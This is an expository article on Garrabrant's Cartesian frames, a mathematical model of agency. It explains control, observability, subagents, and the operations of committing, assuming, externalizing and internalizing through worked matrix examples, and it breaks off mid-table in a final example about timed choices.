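# Garrabrant's four operations on Cartesian frames: committing, assuming, externalizing and internalizing

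## Cartesian frames: modelling an agent by its choices

Cartesian frames are a mathematical model of agents and their environments. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, published the theory in twelve online posts between 22 October and 11 November 2020. He starts with a set of choices, whereas most formal models of agency start with an agent that receives inputs and produces outputs. From the choices, he derives what the agent can control and observe and which smaller agents it contains. The tenth post adds four operations for altering a frame: committing, assuming, externalizing and internalizing.

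### Agents without a fixed boundary

In the standard picture, an agent and its environment are separate and interact through fixed channels. The usual example is AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. At each step, the agent sends out an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI does not know which environment it faces, so it considers every computable one and picks the action with the highest expected reward across them all. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so it cannot be part of any environment it considers.

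*Embedded Agents* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) calls agents of this kind "dualistic" and illustrates them with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. The paper's other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, and is made of the same sort of parts. Her choice of action is itself a fact about that environment, and since she will take only one action, it is unclear what it means for her to choose the best of several. The paper calls the problem of understanding agents like Emmy "embedded agency".

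It is also unclear where Emmy ends. In *Embedded Agency*, a longer version of the argument, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) imagined two robots with the same source code and past experiences. The agent controls one set of movements if we draw its boundary around a single body, but two if we draw it around the program the robots share.

Garrabrant responded by keeping the line between agent and environment but treating it as a way of describing the world, a line that can be redrawn. In his summary of the theory for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah gives the example of a sports match. The agent can be a whole team, with the field and the opposing team as its environment, or a single player, whose environment then also includes the teammates. Both descriptions are legitimate, and each is a "frame" on the same events.

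### The definition

A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds is a triple C = (A, E, ·). A is a set of agent options, E is a set of environment options, and · maps each agent option a and environment option e to the resulting world a·e in W. A possible world is usually a complete history of the world, at whatever level of detail suits the problem. When A and E are finite, the frame is a matrix with agent options as rows, environment options as columns and worlds as entries.

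Garrabrant (2020), in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, works with a small example about the weather. The agent takes an umbrella or does not, and the environment is rain or sun. There are four worlds: ur (umbrella, rain), us (umbrella, sun), nr (no umbrella, rain) and ns (no umbrella, sun). This is the two-option umbrella frame:

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **umbrella** | ur | us |
| **no umbrella** | nr | ns |

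Mathematicians already knew Cartesian frames as Chu spaces. A Chu space consists of two sets and a function that maps each pair of elements, one from each set, to an element of a third set. Chu spaces generalise matrices and partially ordered sets, among other structures, and most work on them uses category theory. Garrabrant renamed them because he interprets them as being about agency, and this interpretation makes different mathematical questions important.

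The matrix also resembles the normal form of a two-player game, with worlds in place of payoffs, but the framework doesn't include a theory of good play. Garrabrant takes it as basic that the agent can freely choose any row, and the theory describes what the agent could do. He leaves what the agent actually does, or should do, to later additions such as utility functions. An option is a possible way for the agent to be, which can be a single action or a policy that covers a year of decisions.

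Cartesian frames start from free choice, which limits the model, and not everyone accepts this. As Rohin notes, one cannot apply the model directly to deterministic physical laws. Once somebody has decided to treat a part of the world as making choices, a frame describes agency from that part's perspective.

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presents part of the theory to philosophers and connects it to the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey's 1965 definition of an act as a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". The paper is about the list of available acts, which decision theorists have mostly taken as given when asking which act is best.

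### Control

A property of the world is the set of possible worlds in which it holds. For example, "it rains" is the set {ur, nr}. A property is *ensurable* if some agent option guarantees it whatever the environment does, which means that option's whole row of the matrix lies inside the set. It is *preventable* if some row lies entirely outside the set, and *controllable* if it is both ensurable and preventable.

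In the two-option frame, the agent controls exactly two properties, carrying an umbrella {ur, us} and not carrying one {nr, ns}. The agent can neither ensure nor prevent rain, since each row has one rainy world and one sunny one. The agent can ensure "umbrella or rain", {ur, us, nr}, by taking the umbrella, but cannot prevent it, since each row contains at least one of these worlds.

Controllable properties serve the same purpose as outputs in the standard picture. An agent that can ensure a property can also ensure everything that follows logically from it, which removes the need to decide whether a speaker's "real" output is the movement of the mouth or the words.

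### Observation

Suppose now that the agent sees the weather before leaving the house. Two further policies become possible, and the result is the four-option umbrella frame:

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **umbrella** | ur | us |
| **no umbrella** | nr | ns |
| **umbrella only if it rains** | ur | ns |
| **umbrella only if it is sunny** | nr | us |

The matrix represents the agent's knowledge of the weather only by the two extra rows, without any sensor or signal. Garrabrant's definition of observation generalises this idea. A property P is *observable* when, for any two rows a and b, the agent also has a row for the policy "if P then a, else b". More exactly, there must be an option c that gives the same world as a in every column where c leads to a world in P, and the same world as b in every other column.

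Let P be rain, a be "umbrella" and b be "no umbrella". The agent then needs the row ur, ns. The two-option frame has no such row, so rain is not observable there. Rain is observable in the four-option frame, which has this row and the rows needed for every other choice of a and b, because its rows contain every combination of a rain entry (ur or nr) with a sun entry (us or ns). Removing just the last row would make rain unobservable, since the agent could no longer carry out "if it rains, no umbrella; else umbrella".

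The complete lists for both frames appear in the slides of a talk, Garrabrant's *Cartesian Frames* (2020):

| | Two-option frame | Four-option frame |
|---|---|---|
| **Controllable** | {ur, us}, {nr, ns} | {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, {ur, ns}, {nr, us} |
| **Observable** | {}, W | {}, {ur, nr}, {us, ns}, W |

The empty set and W are observable in every frame, because the agent never has anything to find out about them. The four-option agent also gains control over whether its umbrella matches the weather, {ur, ns}. Garrabrant deliberately favours neither of two readings of its options. One treats "umbrella" and "no umbrella" as the true options and the other two as policies built out of them. The other starts from "match the weather" and "mismatch the weather" and builds "umbrella" and "no umbrella" out of those.

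### Why nothing is both observed and controlled

No property is both observable and controllable in a frame with at least one environment option. Suppose P is observable and that, in the column for some environment option e, option a produces a world outside P and option b produces a world inside P. By observability, the agent has an option c that amounts to "if P then a, else b". If c produces a world inside P in this column, it must be the same world that a produces, which is outside P. If c produces a world outside P, it must be the same world that b produces, which is inside P. Both cases are contradictory, so every column must lie wholly inside P or wholly outside it. But if P were controllable, one row would lie inside P and another outside it, so every column would contain worlds both inside and outside P.

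An agent that could observe whether it was going to carry an umbrella could adopt the policy of carrying one exactly when it doesn't. Rohin compares this impossible option to the sentence "this sentence is false".

So the environment alone must determine whether an observable property holds. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. In the two-option frame, the environment alone determines whether it rains, but the agent still can't respond to the weather.

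The definition has odd consequences in extreme cases. Suppose a bystander has a single option, and the environment determines which of the four umbrella worlds comes about. The matrix is one row: ur, us, nr, ns. With only one option a, the policy "if P then a, else a" is just a, so the bystander trivially observes every property. An agent that picks the world itself, with four rows and one column, controls every property except the empty one and the whole of W, and those are the only two it observes. Garrabrant grants that this may seem backwards, since one might expect the all-powerful agent to observe everything and the bystander to observe nothing. He answers that in a theory built on choices, the nearest thing to an input is whatever an agent can make its choices depend on. This is consistent, though it takes "observable" some way from its everyday sense of what one can find out by looking.

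### Duals and duplicates

The definition treats A and E alike, so they can be swapped. The *dual* of C, written C*, has the environment options as its rows and the agent options as its columns, so its matrix is the transpose of the original. In the dual of the two-option umbrella frame, the agent chooses the weather and the environment chooses between the two umbrella options. The bystander and the all-powerful agent are duals of each other. Taking the dual twice restores the original frame. Any notion defined for agents also has a counterpart for environments, even if that counterpart has no very natural interpretation.

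Some differences between matrices also don't matter. If two rows have identical entries, the agent has one real option under two labels, and the same is true of the environment when two columns are identical. Two frames are *biextensionally equivalent* if they are the same once we delete duplicate rows and columns and ignore the labels.

The number of duplicates depends on how finely the worlds describe things. Garrabrant and colleagues describe someone who may or may not ask for chocolate, when the snacks on offer are oranges only, apples only, oranges and chocolate, or apples and chocolate. If the worlds record which snack the person gets, all four columns are different. If they record only enjoyment, scored as 2 for any fruit and 3 for chocolate, apples and oranges are indistinguishable and only two distinct columns remain. Garrabrant generally counts equivalent frames as the same, so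 the worlds matter and the labels for options can be discarded.

### Two kinds of subagent

An *additive subagent* faces the same environment as the original agent but has fewer options. The standard example is a person who has committed to carrying an umbrella, which leaves only the row ur, us of the two-option frame. The original agent chooses from a set Y and the subagent from a subset X of Y. The environment's options stay the same, and each remaining pair of choices leads to the same world as before. The subagent is called "additive" because adding the missing options gives back the original agent.

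A *multiplicative subagent* makes part of a larger agent's choice, as a football player does within a team. Let X be the player's options, Y the options of the rest of the team, and Z the possibilities for everything outside the team. The choices x, y and z determine a world f(x, y, z). In the team's frame, the agent chooses the pair (x, y) and the environment supplies z. In the player's frame, the agent chooses only x, and the environment supplies both y and z. The two frames have the same worlds and differ only in the boundary between agent and environment. The term "multiplicative" refers to the team's set of options, which is the product X × Y.

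Being on a team can reduce an individual's control, as an example from Rohin shows. Alice and Bob can each press a button, and the possible worlds differ only in whether anybody pressed it. As a team they control the button completely. Alice alone can ensure that somebody presses it, but she can't prevent it, because Bob might. The two individual frames also don't determine the team, because they would be the same if a third person could press the button too. Distinguishing worlds by who pressed it would remove the ambiguity.

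Both relations are special cases of the *subagent* relation. C is a subagent of D if, up to biextensional equivalence, C's choice and some additional environment together determine which option D takes, and that option is then combined with D's own environment. In the additive case, the additional environment has only one option, so C's choice alone determines D's. In the multiplicative case, it may have many, but every one of D's options must result from some combination of C's choice and the additional environment.

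A general subagent need not meet either condition, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent relation is a commitment followed by membership of a team, which Garrabrant calls the first decomposition theorem. Deleting from D every option that never comes up as an outcome of C's game leaves D after a commitment, and C is a member of the team that D has then become. In Garrabrant's example, a group of children chooses between baseball and football. The group commits to football, and Alice is one of the players, with options and surroundings quite different from those she would have had in baseball.

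## Committing and assuming: removing options from the agent or the environment

Committing deletes rows from a frame's matrix, and assuming deletes columns. For a frame C = (A, E, ·) and a subset B of the agent's options A, Commit^B(C) is the frame (B, E, ·), in which the agent has promised to choose from B. For a subset F of the environment's options E, Assume^F(C) is the frame (A, F, ·), in which we suppose that the environment's option comes from F. The remaining cells contain the same worlds as before. Each operation also has an "outside" version, which deletes the named options instead of keeping them, so Commit^\B(C) is (A\B, E, ·) and Assume^\F(C) is (A, E\F, ·).

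Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a driver with a choice of three roads, where the worlds are numbers for how much she likes the outcome:

| | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **seaside** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **country road** | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If she commits to staying off the country road, she removes the last row. Before the commitment she could ensure an outcome of at least 6, but afterwards she can ensure only 5, by taking the highway. If she instead assumes sun, one column is left (7, 5, 6), and she can ensure a 7. The driver is the same person before and after her commitment, so the relation that links a player to a team also links an agent to its later self.

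An agent that makes a commitment may still have choices to make. In an example from Rohin, Alice can cook or eat out, and if she commits to eating out, she still has to pick a restaurant. The committed Alice is an additive subagent, with fewer options than the original Alice. In *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* (2020), the ninth post of the series, Garrabrant contrasts additive subagents with multiplicative ones, whose options are less refined.

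Commit^B(C) and Commit^\B(C) divide the rows of C between them, and Garrabrant calls them "brothers" in C. We can think of Alice as a supervisor who decides whether the restaurant-chooser or the recipe-chooser acts. If we recombined two brothers and let the environment pick its option separately for each, the driver would face nine combinations of weather, and the weather could depend on whether she had given up the country road. Keeping only the three combinations in which both brothers have the same weather gives back the original frame.

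### Duals and super-environments

Deleting columns from a matrix and then transposing it gives the same result as transposing first and then deleting the corresponding rows. So committing and assuming are duals: (Assume^F(C))* = Commit^F(C*), and (Commit^B(C))* = Assume^B(C*).

Committing yields an additive subagent. Similarly, for environments, Garrabrant and colleagues call C an additive sub-environment of D if D* is an additive subagent of C*. This condition holds when D is Assume^F(C), because D* is then C* after a commitment. Assume^F(C) is therefore an additive *super*-environment of C.

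The names consistently use "sub" for the frame with the weaker agent. An agent is weaker after a commitment than before it, and weaker without an assumption than with it. The term "super-environment" can still sound backwards, because it refers to the frame with fewer environment options. In a later post, Garrabrant calls the results of assuming "sub-environments", which fits everyday usage but not the definition.

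### Committing to and assuming a property

The definitions so far require us to name particular rows or columns. Garrabrant's preferred versions start from a set S of possible worlds, so they apply to any frame over W:

- Commit^S(C) keeps the rows that lie wholly in S, which are the options that ensure S.
- Commit^\S(C) keeps all the other rows.
- Assume^S(C) keeps the columns that lie wholly in S.
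- Assume^\S(C) keeps all the other columns.

Duplicate rows have the same entries, so these versions keep or remove them together, and the same is true of duplicate columns. These versions therefore turn equivalent frames into equivalent frames.

Commit^\S removes only the options that guarantee S, so it is weaker than a commitment to making S false. In the two-option umbrella frame, let R = {ur, nr} be rain. The agent can't ensure rain or sun, so no row lies wholly in R or wholly in W\R. Commit^R and Commit^(W\R), the commitments to rain and to sun, therefore each leave the agent with no options. Commit^\R leaves the frame unchanged, because the agent has no option that guarantees rain.

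The gap can also be partial. Let U = {ur, us} be the set of worlds in which the agent carries an umbrella. In the four-option frame, Commit^\U deletes only the row "umbrella", leaving three options, two of which still lead to an umbrella in some weather. Commit^(W\U) leaves only "no umbrella".

The two readings agree for columns whenever the environment alone determines whether the property holds. For example, Assume^\R and Assume^(W\R) both leave only the sun column in either umbrella frame.

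### What the agent gains and loses

Committing deletes rows, which can't create a row that lies inside a property, so it never adds an ensurable, preventable or controllable property. Assuming deletes columns, which only shortens the rows. A row that lay inside a property still does, so assuming never removes an ensurable, preventable or controllable property.

Assuming never removes an observable property either. If some row carries out "if P then a, else b" in every column, it still does so in the columns that remain.

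Committing can remove an agent's ability to observe a property or give it that ability. The four-option agent can no longer observe rain once it gives up a conditional row. But if the agent of the two-option frame commits to the umbrella, it has one row left and, like the bystander, trivially observes every property, because it has no decisions left that information could affect.

Both operations have extreme cases. For example, assuming U in the two-option frame deletes the entire environment, because no column lies wholly in U. Every property is then vacuously ensurable, preventable and observable, because there is no column to provide a counterexample. This is why the theorem that nothing is both controllable and observable requires at least one environment option.

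Committing and assuming don't always have opposite effects. Suppose a handshake happens only if both the agent and the environment offer a hand. If the agent commits to not offering one, there is no handshake in either column. If the agent assumes that the environment won't offer one, there is no handshake in either row. Deleting duplicate rows and columns reduces both frames to the same single cell. Garrabrant uses a case like this to distinguish two senses of a "stronger" agent, one with more options and one whose environment can do less to interfere.

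### The meteor

Assumptions also repair an awkward feature of the definition of control. Suppose that a meteor might strike before the agent is born, in which case there is no question of umbrellas. This adds a world m and a column to the four-option frame:

| | rain | sun | meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **umbrella** | ur | us | m |
| **no umbrella** | nr | ns | m |
| **umbrella only if it rains** | ur | ns | m |
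| **umbrella only if it is sunny** | nr | us | m |

Every row now contains m. Any property the agent can ensure must therefore include m, and any property it can prevent must exclude m, so the agent has lost all four of its controllable properties, even though the meteor is unlikely and has nothing to do with umbrellas. It can still ensure weaker properties, such as {ur, us, m}, "if there is no meteor, I carry an umbrella". Garrabrant's slides also list {m} among this frame's eight observable properties, although the agent doesn't exist when the meteor strikes. All the rows agree in that column, so the agent trivially carries out every policy that depends on the meteor.

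Let M = {m}. Assume^\M deletes the meteor column and returns the four-option frame, with exactly the four controllable properties it had before: {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, {ur, ns} and {nr, us}. (If we still count m as a possible world, each of these also has a version that includes m, but the two versions differ only on m, which no longer appears in the matrix.) The agent gains no power over meteors, but we recover the ordinary sense of control, in which people control whether they carry umbrellas, given that the world doesn't end first. Garrabrant mentions that one could also avoid the problem by treating ensurable properties as the agent's outputs, but he keeps the emphasis on controllable properties because they behave better elsewhere in the theory.

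### Observation as a product

Assuming also gives a new way to define observation, using the product of two frames. The *product* of C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆), written C & D, has the pairs (a, b) as its agent options, and its environment options are those of E and F pooled together. The world is a · e if the environment's option is some e from E, and b ⋆ f if it is some f from F. The environment's option therefore determines which of the two frames applies, and the agent has an option for each.

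Let one game be a rainy day, with the single column ur, nr, and the other a sunny day, with the single column us, ns. The agent's plans for the two days combine into four pairs:

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **umbrella, umbrella** | ur | us |
| **none, none** | nr | ns |
| **umbrella, none** | ur | ns |
| **none, umbrella** | nr | us |

This is the four-option frame. The two conditional policies, which the earlier description had to add as extra rows, come from the pairing.

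By definition, rain is observable in C exactly when C is equivalent to Assume^R(C) & Assume^(W\R)(C). To test this, we split the frame into its rainy and sunny columns, recombine them with &, and check whether the result is equivalent to C.

For the four-option frame, assuming rain leaves the column ur, nr, ur, nr, which reduces to ur, nr when duplicates are removed. Assuming sun likewise gives the column us, ns. The product of these two columns is the four-option frame, so rain is observable in that frame. The two-option frame splits into the same two columns, so their product is again the four-option frame. Rain is not observable in the two-option frame because the agent lacks the policies in the product's two extra rows.

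The same reasoning works in general. If P is observable, the environment alone determines it, so every column ends up in one of the two parts. The pair (a, b) represents the policy "if P then a, else b", which is already a row of C. Conversely, a product contains every pairing of plans, so its agent can follow one plan where P holds and another where it doesn't. If the environment doesn't determine P, the test fails at the first step. For example, splitting the two-option frame by whether the agent carries an umbrella deletes both columns from both parts, and no product can restore them, a point Rohin also makes.

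The definition extends to any finite partition of W, with one assumption for each part. For example, the meteor frame is the product of the rain column, the sun column and the single cell m.

### Observation as teamwork

Garrabrant prefers another, more complicated definition that replaces the product with the *tensor*, written C ⊗ D. The tensor combines the agents of two frames into a team. The team's options are again the pairs (a, b), but both choices take effect together.

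The team's environment is the hard part to define. For C's agent, its teammate is part of the environment, so an environment option for the team must specify which option in E results from each choice b, and which option in F results from each choice a. Formally, it is a pair of functions g: A → F and h: B → E such that a·h(b) = b⋆g(a) for all a and b. The two sides of the equation describe the same event from each teammate's perspective, so the tensor keeps only the pairs of functions for which both sides always give the same world.

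Garrabrant's example is a vote by Jack, Kate and Luke on whether to hold a party. If the worlds record who voted in favour, the tensor of Jack's and Kate's frames has four rows, one for each combination of their votes, and two columns, one for each vote by Luke. If the worlds record only whether the party happens, the tensor has six columns. This is because the tensor includes every environment that fits both frames, and the frames no longer contain enough information to exclude stranger voting rules, such as one under which Luke alone decides.

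To define observation this way, we need parts that are "powerless outside" their own case. An agent is powerless outside S if, in every column that contains a world outside S, all its options lead to the same world. Write 1_S for the frame of a bystander with one option, whose environment picks any world in S. The rainy-day part of the four-option frame is then Assume^R(C) & 1_(W\R):

| | rain | sun, with umbrella | sun, without |
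|---|---|---|---|
| **umbrella if it rains** | ur | us | ns |
| **no umbrella if it rains** | nr | us | ns |

This agent decides what happens in the rain and sees its own behaviour on sunny days as an outside process. In the sunny-day part, rain and sun swap roles, so the columns are sun, rain with an umbrella and rain without.

There are nine possible functions in each direction, so the team has 81 candidate environments, but only two satisfy the equation. In one, it rains and the rainy-day part's choice determines the world, and in the other, it is sunny and the sunny-day part's choice does. The tensor therefore has four rows and two columns and is the four-option frame. The two-option frame yields the same two parts and the same tensor, so it fails this test too. The tensor and product definitions agree for any agent with at least one option.

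The product and the tensor suggest different pictures of what happens when an agent learns something. In the product, each part is guaranteed that the world is in its case, and the other worlds are removed. Garrabrant calls this "updateful". In the tensor, all the worlds remain, and each part is guaranteed only that its choices make no difference outside its case. He calls this "updateless", a term from decision theory for an agent that chooses a policy across all the possibilities instead of discarding those that its observations rule out. On this view, an agent that sees rain becomes the version of itself whose choices matter only in the rain.

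He prefers the updateless picture because he expects it to handle approximate observation better. If a part of an agent has only a very small effect on worlds in which it doesn't make its observation, we can still think of it as nearly powerless there. Assuming can't represent this, since it either keeps a column or deletes it. The argument is informal, because a frame has no measure of how small an effect is, and Garrabrant and colleagues leave adding probabilities to future work. Unlike the parts of the product, the parts of the tensor are also subagents of C.

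### Promises as teammates

Assuming can also be defined compactly with the tensor: Assume^S(C) ≅ 1_S ⊗ C, where ≅ means that the frames differ only in their labels. Garrabrant describes 1_S as a powerless agent that has been promised S. When it joins C's agent in a team, the promise must hold for the whole team, so only the columns that lie wholly in S remain. The new member adds no choices, so the team is C's agent with the promise added.

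Committing has a matching formula, Commit^S(C) ≅ 1_S ⊸ C. The operation ⊸ is pronounced "lollipop", and Garrabrant describes C ⊸ D as "D with a C-shaped hole in it". His example is a football team with one player removed, whose environment is the team's usual surroundings plus the missing player. An agent option of C ⊸ D is a way of fitting C's agent into the role of D's agent. Formally, for C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆), it is a pair of functions g: A → B and h: F → E with g(a)⋆f = a·h(f) for all a and f.

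In 1_S ⊸ C, the hole is shaped like a promise that S will happen. The bystander has only one option, so g picks out a single row of C, and h must match every entry of that row with a world in S. This is possible only for rows that lie wholly in S, which are the rows Commit^S keeps. Garrabrant admits that this is less intuitive than the formula for assuming. On his reading, an agent can make room for a promise of S only by being the kind of agent that always guarantees S.

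## Externalizing and internalizing: moving choices across the boundary

Committing and assuming delete options, while externalizing and internalizing keep every possible world in the frame and change which side chooses between them. Externalizing moves part of the agent's choice into the environment, and internalizing moves part of the environment's choice into the agent.

### Splitting Alice's decision

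In Rohin's example, Alice can eat out or cook, and she also has to decide where to eat or what to cook. Suppose she knows two restaurants, one Thai and one Italian, and three recipes, for soup, curry and an omelette. Suppose also that nothing outside Alice matters, so her frame has five rows and one column.

A partition B of Alice's options A divides them into nonempty parts that don't overlap and together cover A. Here the parts are the restaurants and the recipes. A/B is the set of functions q that pick one option q(b) from each part b. Each function is a plan, such as "Thai if eating out, curry if cooking", and Alice has 2 × 3 = 6 of them.

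Garrabrant's tenth post, *Committing, Assuming, Externalizing, and Internalizing* (2020), uses B to define two operations:

- External^B(C) = (A/B, B × E, ⋆), where q ⋆ (b, e) = q(b)·e.
- External^/B(C) = (B, A/B × E, ⋄), where b ⋄ (q, e) = q(b)·e.

In External^B(C), the environment chooses between eating out and cooking, and the agent has a plan for both:

| | eat out | cook |
|---|---|---|
| **Thai, soup** | Thai | soup |
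| **Thai, curry** | Thai | curry |
| **Thai, omelette** | Thai | omelette |
| **Italian, soup** | Italian | soup |
| **Italian, curry** | Italian | curry |
| **Italian, omelette** | Italian | omelette |

Rohin interprets this agent as the low-level part of Alice's mind, which has to pursue whatever goal a high-level planner sets. The planner is now part of the environment. In External^/B(C), which Garrabrant calls "externalizing mod B", the planner is the agent and has two options, while the environment supplies one of the six plans. This frame's matrix is the transpose of the one above because Alice's original environment had only one possible state.

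If Alice had committed to eating out, she would have two options, and the three home-cooked meals would no longer be possible. Externalizing the same decision leaves all five meals possible and gives her six options, since each option specifies what she would eat under either instruction.

The two new agents are teammates who together make up Alice. One picks a part b, the other picks a plan q, and q(b) is one of Alice's original options. Every option a arises in this way, from the part that contains a and any plan that picks a from that part. There are 12 combinations for five options, because the recipe in the plan makes no difference when Alice eats out, and the restaurant makes none when she cooks. Each restaurant comes up three times and each recipe twice, and deleting the duplicates gives back the original frame. Garrabrant calls such teammates "sisters" in C. (In a footnote, Garrabrant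 and colleagues describe the match between options and combinations as one-to-one. Alice is a counterexample, but their proof only needs the frames to be equivalent.)

Both agents are therefore multiplicative subagents of Alice. Any choice moved out of the agent moves into the environment, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that C is a multiplicative subagent of D exactly when C is a multiplicative sub-environment of D. The additive versions of these relations, which describe committing and assuming, are not equivalent.

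### Moving choices into the agent

Internalizing is the dual of externalizing. Let F be a partition of the environment's options E, so that E/F is the set of functions that pick one environment option from each part. The two versions are:

- Internal^F(C) = (F × A, E/F, ⋆), where (f, a) ⋆ q = a·q(f).
- Internal^/F(C) = (E/F × A, F, ⋄), where (q, a) ⋄ f = a·q(f).

In Internal^F(C), the agent chooses a part f in addition to its own option a, and the environment keeps only the choice within each part. In Internal^/F(C), the environment chooses the part and the agent chooses within it. We get the same results by transposing the matrix, externalizing, and transposing back: (Internal^F(C))* ≅ External^F(C*), and likewise for the other version. The original agent is a multiplicative subagent of the new one.

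We can make Alice a single agent again by internalizing the choice between the two columns of her six-plan frame. The agent then picks both a column and a plan, which gives 12 rows and one column. Removing duplicate rows leaves her original five options.

### Starting from a question about the world

As with committing and assuming, Garrabrant prefers versions that apply to any frame with the same set W of possible worlds. These versions start from a partition V of W, which we can think of as a question with one answer for each part. For example, "does it rain?" divides the umbrella worlds into {ur, nr} and {us, ns}. External^V(C) is External^B(C), where B puts two rows in the same part if their answers match in every column. Internal^V(C) is Internal^F(C), where F puts two columns in the same part if their answers match in every row. External^/V and Internal^/V use the same B and F. All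 four turn equivalent frames into equivalent frames, so we can delete duplicates between steps.

In the two-option umbrella frame, both rows give the answers "rain, sun", so B has a single part. Externalizing rain therefore changes nothing, since the agent still picks one of two rows and the environment has nothing new to choose. If V is instead "does the agent carry an umbrella?", the rows give different answers, so each forms its own part. Only one function picks an option from each part, so the agent has one option, and the environment chooses both the weather and the umbrella. The result is the bystander's frame, with the single row ur, us, nr, ns.

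The two columns differ on whether it rains, so internalizing rain gives the agent the choice between them. The agent then has four options: ur, nr, us and ns. The environment has only one, so the agent is all-powerful and picks the world.

The four-option frame gives the same results except in one case:

| | Two-option frame | Four-option frame |
|---|---|---|
| **Externalize rain** | no change | no change |
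| **Externalize umbrella** | bystander | bystander |
| **Internalize rain** | all-powerful agent | all-powerful agent |
| **Internalize umbrella** | no change | all-powerful agent |

Internalizing the umbrella in the four-option frame gives the agent control of the weather, even though the agent already decides whether to carry an umbrella. Under the policy "umbrella only if it rains", the weather affects whether the agent carries one, so the frame's two columns belong to different parts.

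### The round trip

Garrabrant and colleagues introduce internalizing as "the inverse operation" to externalizing. It moves choices in the opposite direction but, as Rohin points out, doesn't generally undo externalizing. For example, externalizing rain does nothing to the two-option frame, but internalizing it afterwards lets the agent control the weather.

The umbrella shows another way in which the original frame can fail to come back. Externalizing the umbrella in the two-option frame produces the bystander. If we then internalize it, the agent chooses between {ur, us} and {nr, ns}, and the environment has an option for every way of picking one world from each:

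| | rain | rain only with umbrella | rain only without umbrella | sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **umbrella** | ur | ur | us | us |
| **no umbrella** | nr | ns | nr | ns |

The agent has its two options again, but the environment has gained two columns in which the weather depends on the umbrella. The frame in the Alice example returned to its original form only because her environment contained no other choices.

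We can also internalize rain first and then externalize it. Internalizing rain in the two-option frame gives the all-powerful agent, with rows ur, nr, us and ns. To externalize rain, we group these rows into {ur, nr} and {us, ns}. This gives the four-option frame, in which the agent has four plans, one for each way of picking a rainy world and a sunny world, and the environment chooses between rain and sun. If we start from the four-option frame instead, internalizing rain also gives the all-powerful agent, so externalizing it returns us to the four-option frame.

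The round trip therefore restores the frame in which rain is observable and changes the frame in which it isn't. Garrabrant proves that this holds in general. For a frame whose agent has at least one option, and a finite partition V of the worlds, V is observable exactly when

C ≃ External^V(Internal^V(C)),

where ≃ is biextensional equivalence. (A partition is observable when each of its parts is.)

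One half of the proof shows that the round trip from any frame ends in a frame where V is observable. After internalizing, the agent's choice alone determines the answer to V, because the environment can only choose between columns that give the same answer. Externalizing then groups the rows by answer. The new environment picks the answer, and the new agent's options are all the plans that pick one old row for each answer. Given any two plans, the agent also has the plan that follows one of them for some answers and the other for the rest, which is what observability requires. So if the round trip gives back C, V is observable in C.

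For the other half, suppose V is observable in C, which means that each column has a definite answer. Internalizing lets the agent pick an answer and a row, while the environment picks a column for each answer. After externalizing, the environment picks the answer again, and the agent picks a row for each answer. Only the column for the actual answer affects the world, so the columns reduce to the original ones. The agent now chooses among all policies of the form "if the answer is this, do a; if it is that, do b", and C already had a row for each of these because V is observable.

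When the environment doesn't settle V, internalizing V and then externalizing it can take options away from the agent. For example, internalizing the umbrella leaves the two-option frame unchanged, and then externalizing it produces the bystander. The bystander trivially observes the umbrella, but its frame differs from the original.

In Garrabrant's interpretation, an agent that has internalized V can tie its other choices to V however it likes. Externalizing V then removes the agent's control over V but not its ability to tie its other choices to V, which he identifies with observation. Rohin similarly explains that externalizing a property by definition lets the agent condition on it. This is true if the property has been internalized first, but not of externalizing alone. A reader of the tenth post made the stronger claim that V is always observable in External^V(C), and Garrabrant replied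 with the example of rain in the two-option frame. The reader had put the two rows in separate parts, which would have left a single option and made everything trivially observable. The rows actually share a part, and the agent is no better informed than before.

Garrabrant also suggested that the reader's condition might be a weaker notion of observation, perhaps closer to the everyday one. Under this notion, an agent observes V if V is observable in External^V(C). The agent of the two-option frame would then observe whether it is carrying an umbrella, which the original definition rules out, but it still wouldn't observe the rain.

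### Repeating an operation

All the operations defined from worlds are idempotent, meaning that applying one a second time changes nothing. This is easy to see for committing and assuming, since the first application has already deleted every row or column that the second would delete.

After External^V, all rows give the same answer in any given column. A second application puts all the rows in one part, so the agent can still pick any row, the environment gets no new choices, and the frame stays the same. After External^/V, any two rows give different answers in at least one column. A second application therefore puts each row in its own part. Only one function picks a row from every part, so the frame again stays the same. The results for internalizing follow by duality.

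Garrabrant and colleagues state idempotence for the versions defined from options, but their claim is not well formed here. They take a subset B of A and a partition F of E, then apply Assume to B and External to F. But Assume needs a subset of E, and External needs a partition of A. Swapping the letters fixes the first application of External but not the second. After externalizing B, the agent's options are the functions in A/B, and B doesn't partition that set. In Alice's case, B sorts meals into restaurants and recipes, whereas the new agent's options are plans that each include one restaurant and one recipe. External^/B has the same problem, because its agent's options are the parts of B. Both versions of internalizing have this problem too.

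The informal argument is that externalizing a choice a second time should have no effect, because the choice is already external. The argument works if we specify the choice by a partition V of the set of worlds W, as Garrabrant did in 2020, because W stays the same when the options change.

### Time

A frame has no built-in time, but Garrabrant uses externalizing to represent a sequence of moves by an agent. If possible worlds are complete histories, each moment gives a partition T of W, in which two histories belong to the same part if they agree up to that moment. Later moments give finer partitions. This is an updateless view of time, in which passing through time distinguishes worlds instead of eliminating them.

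V is *observable after time T* if it is observable in External^T(C). In this frame, the choices that affect history up to T have moved from the agent to the environment, so V is observable if the agent's remaining choices can depend on it.

In Garrabrant's example, Yosef and Zoe choose a three-digit binary number. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe the second and Yosef the third. Zoe can pick 0, pick 1, copy the first digit or reverse it. Yosef picks a first digit and one of four policies for the third, which gives him eight options:

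| First digit, third digit | Zoe: 0 | Zoe: 1 | Zoe: copy | Zoe: reverse |
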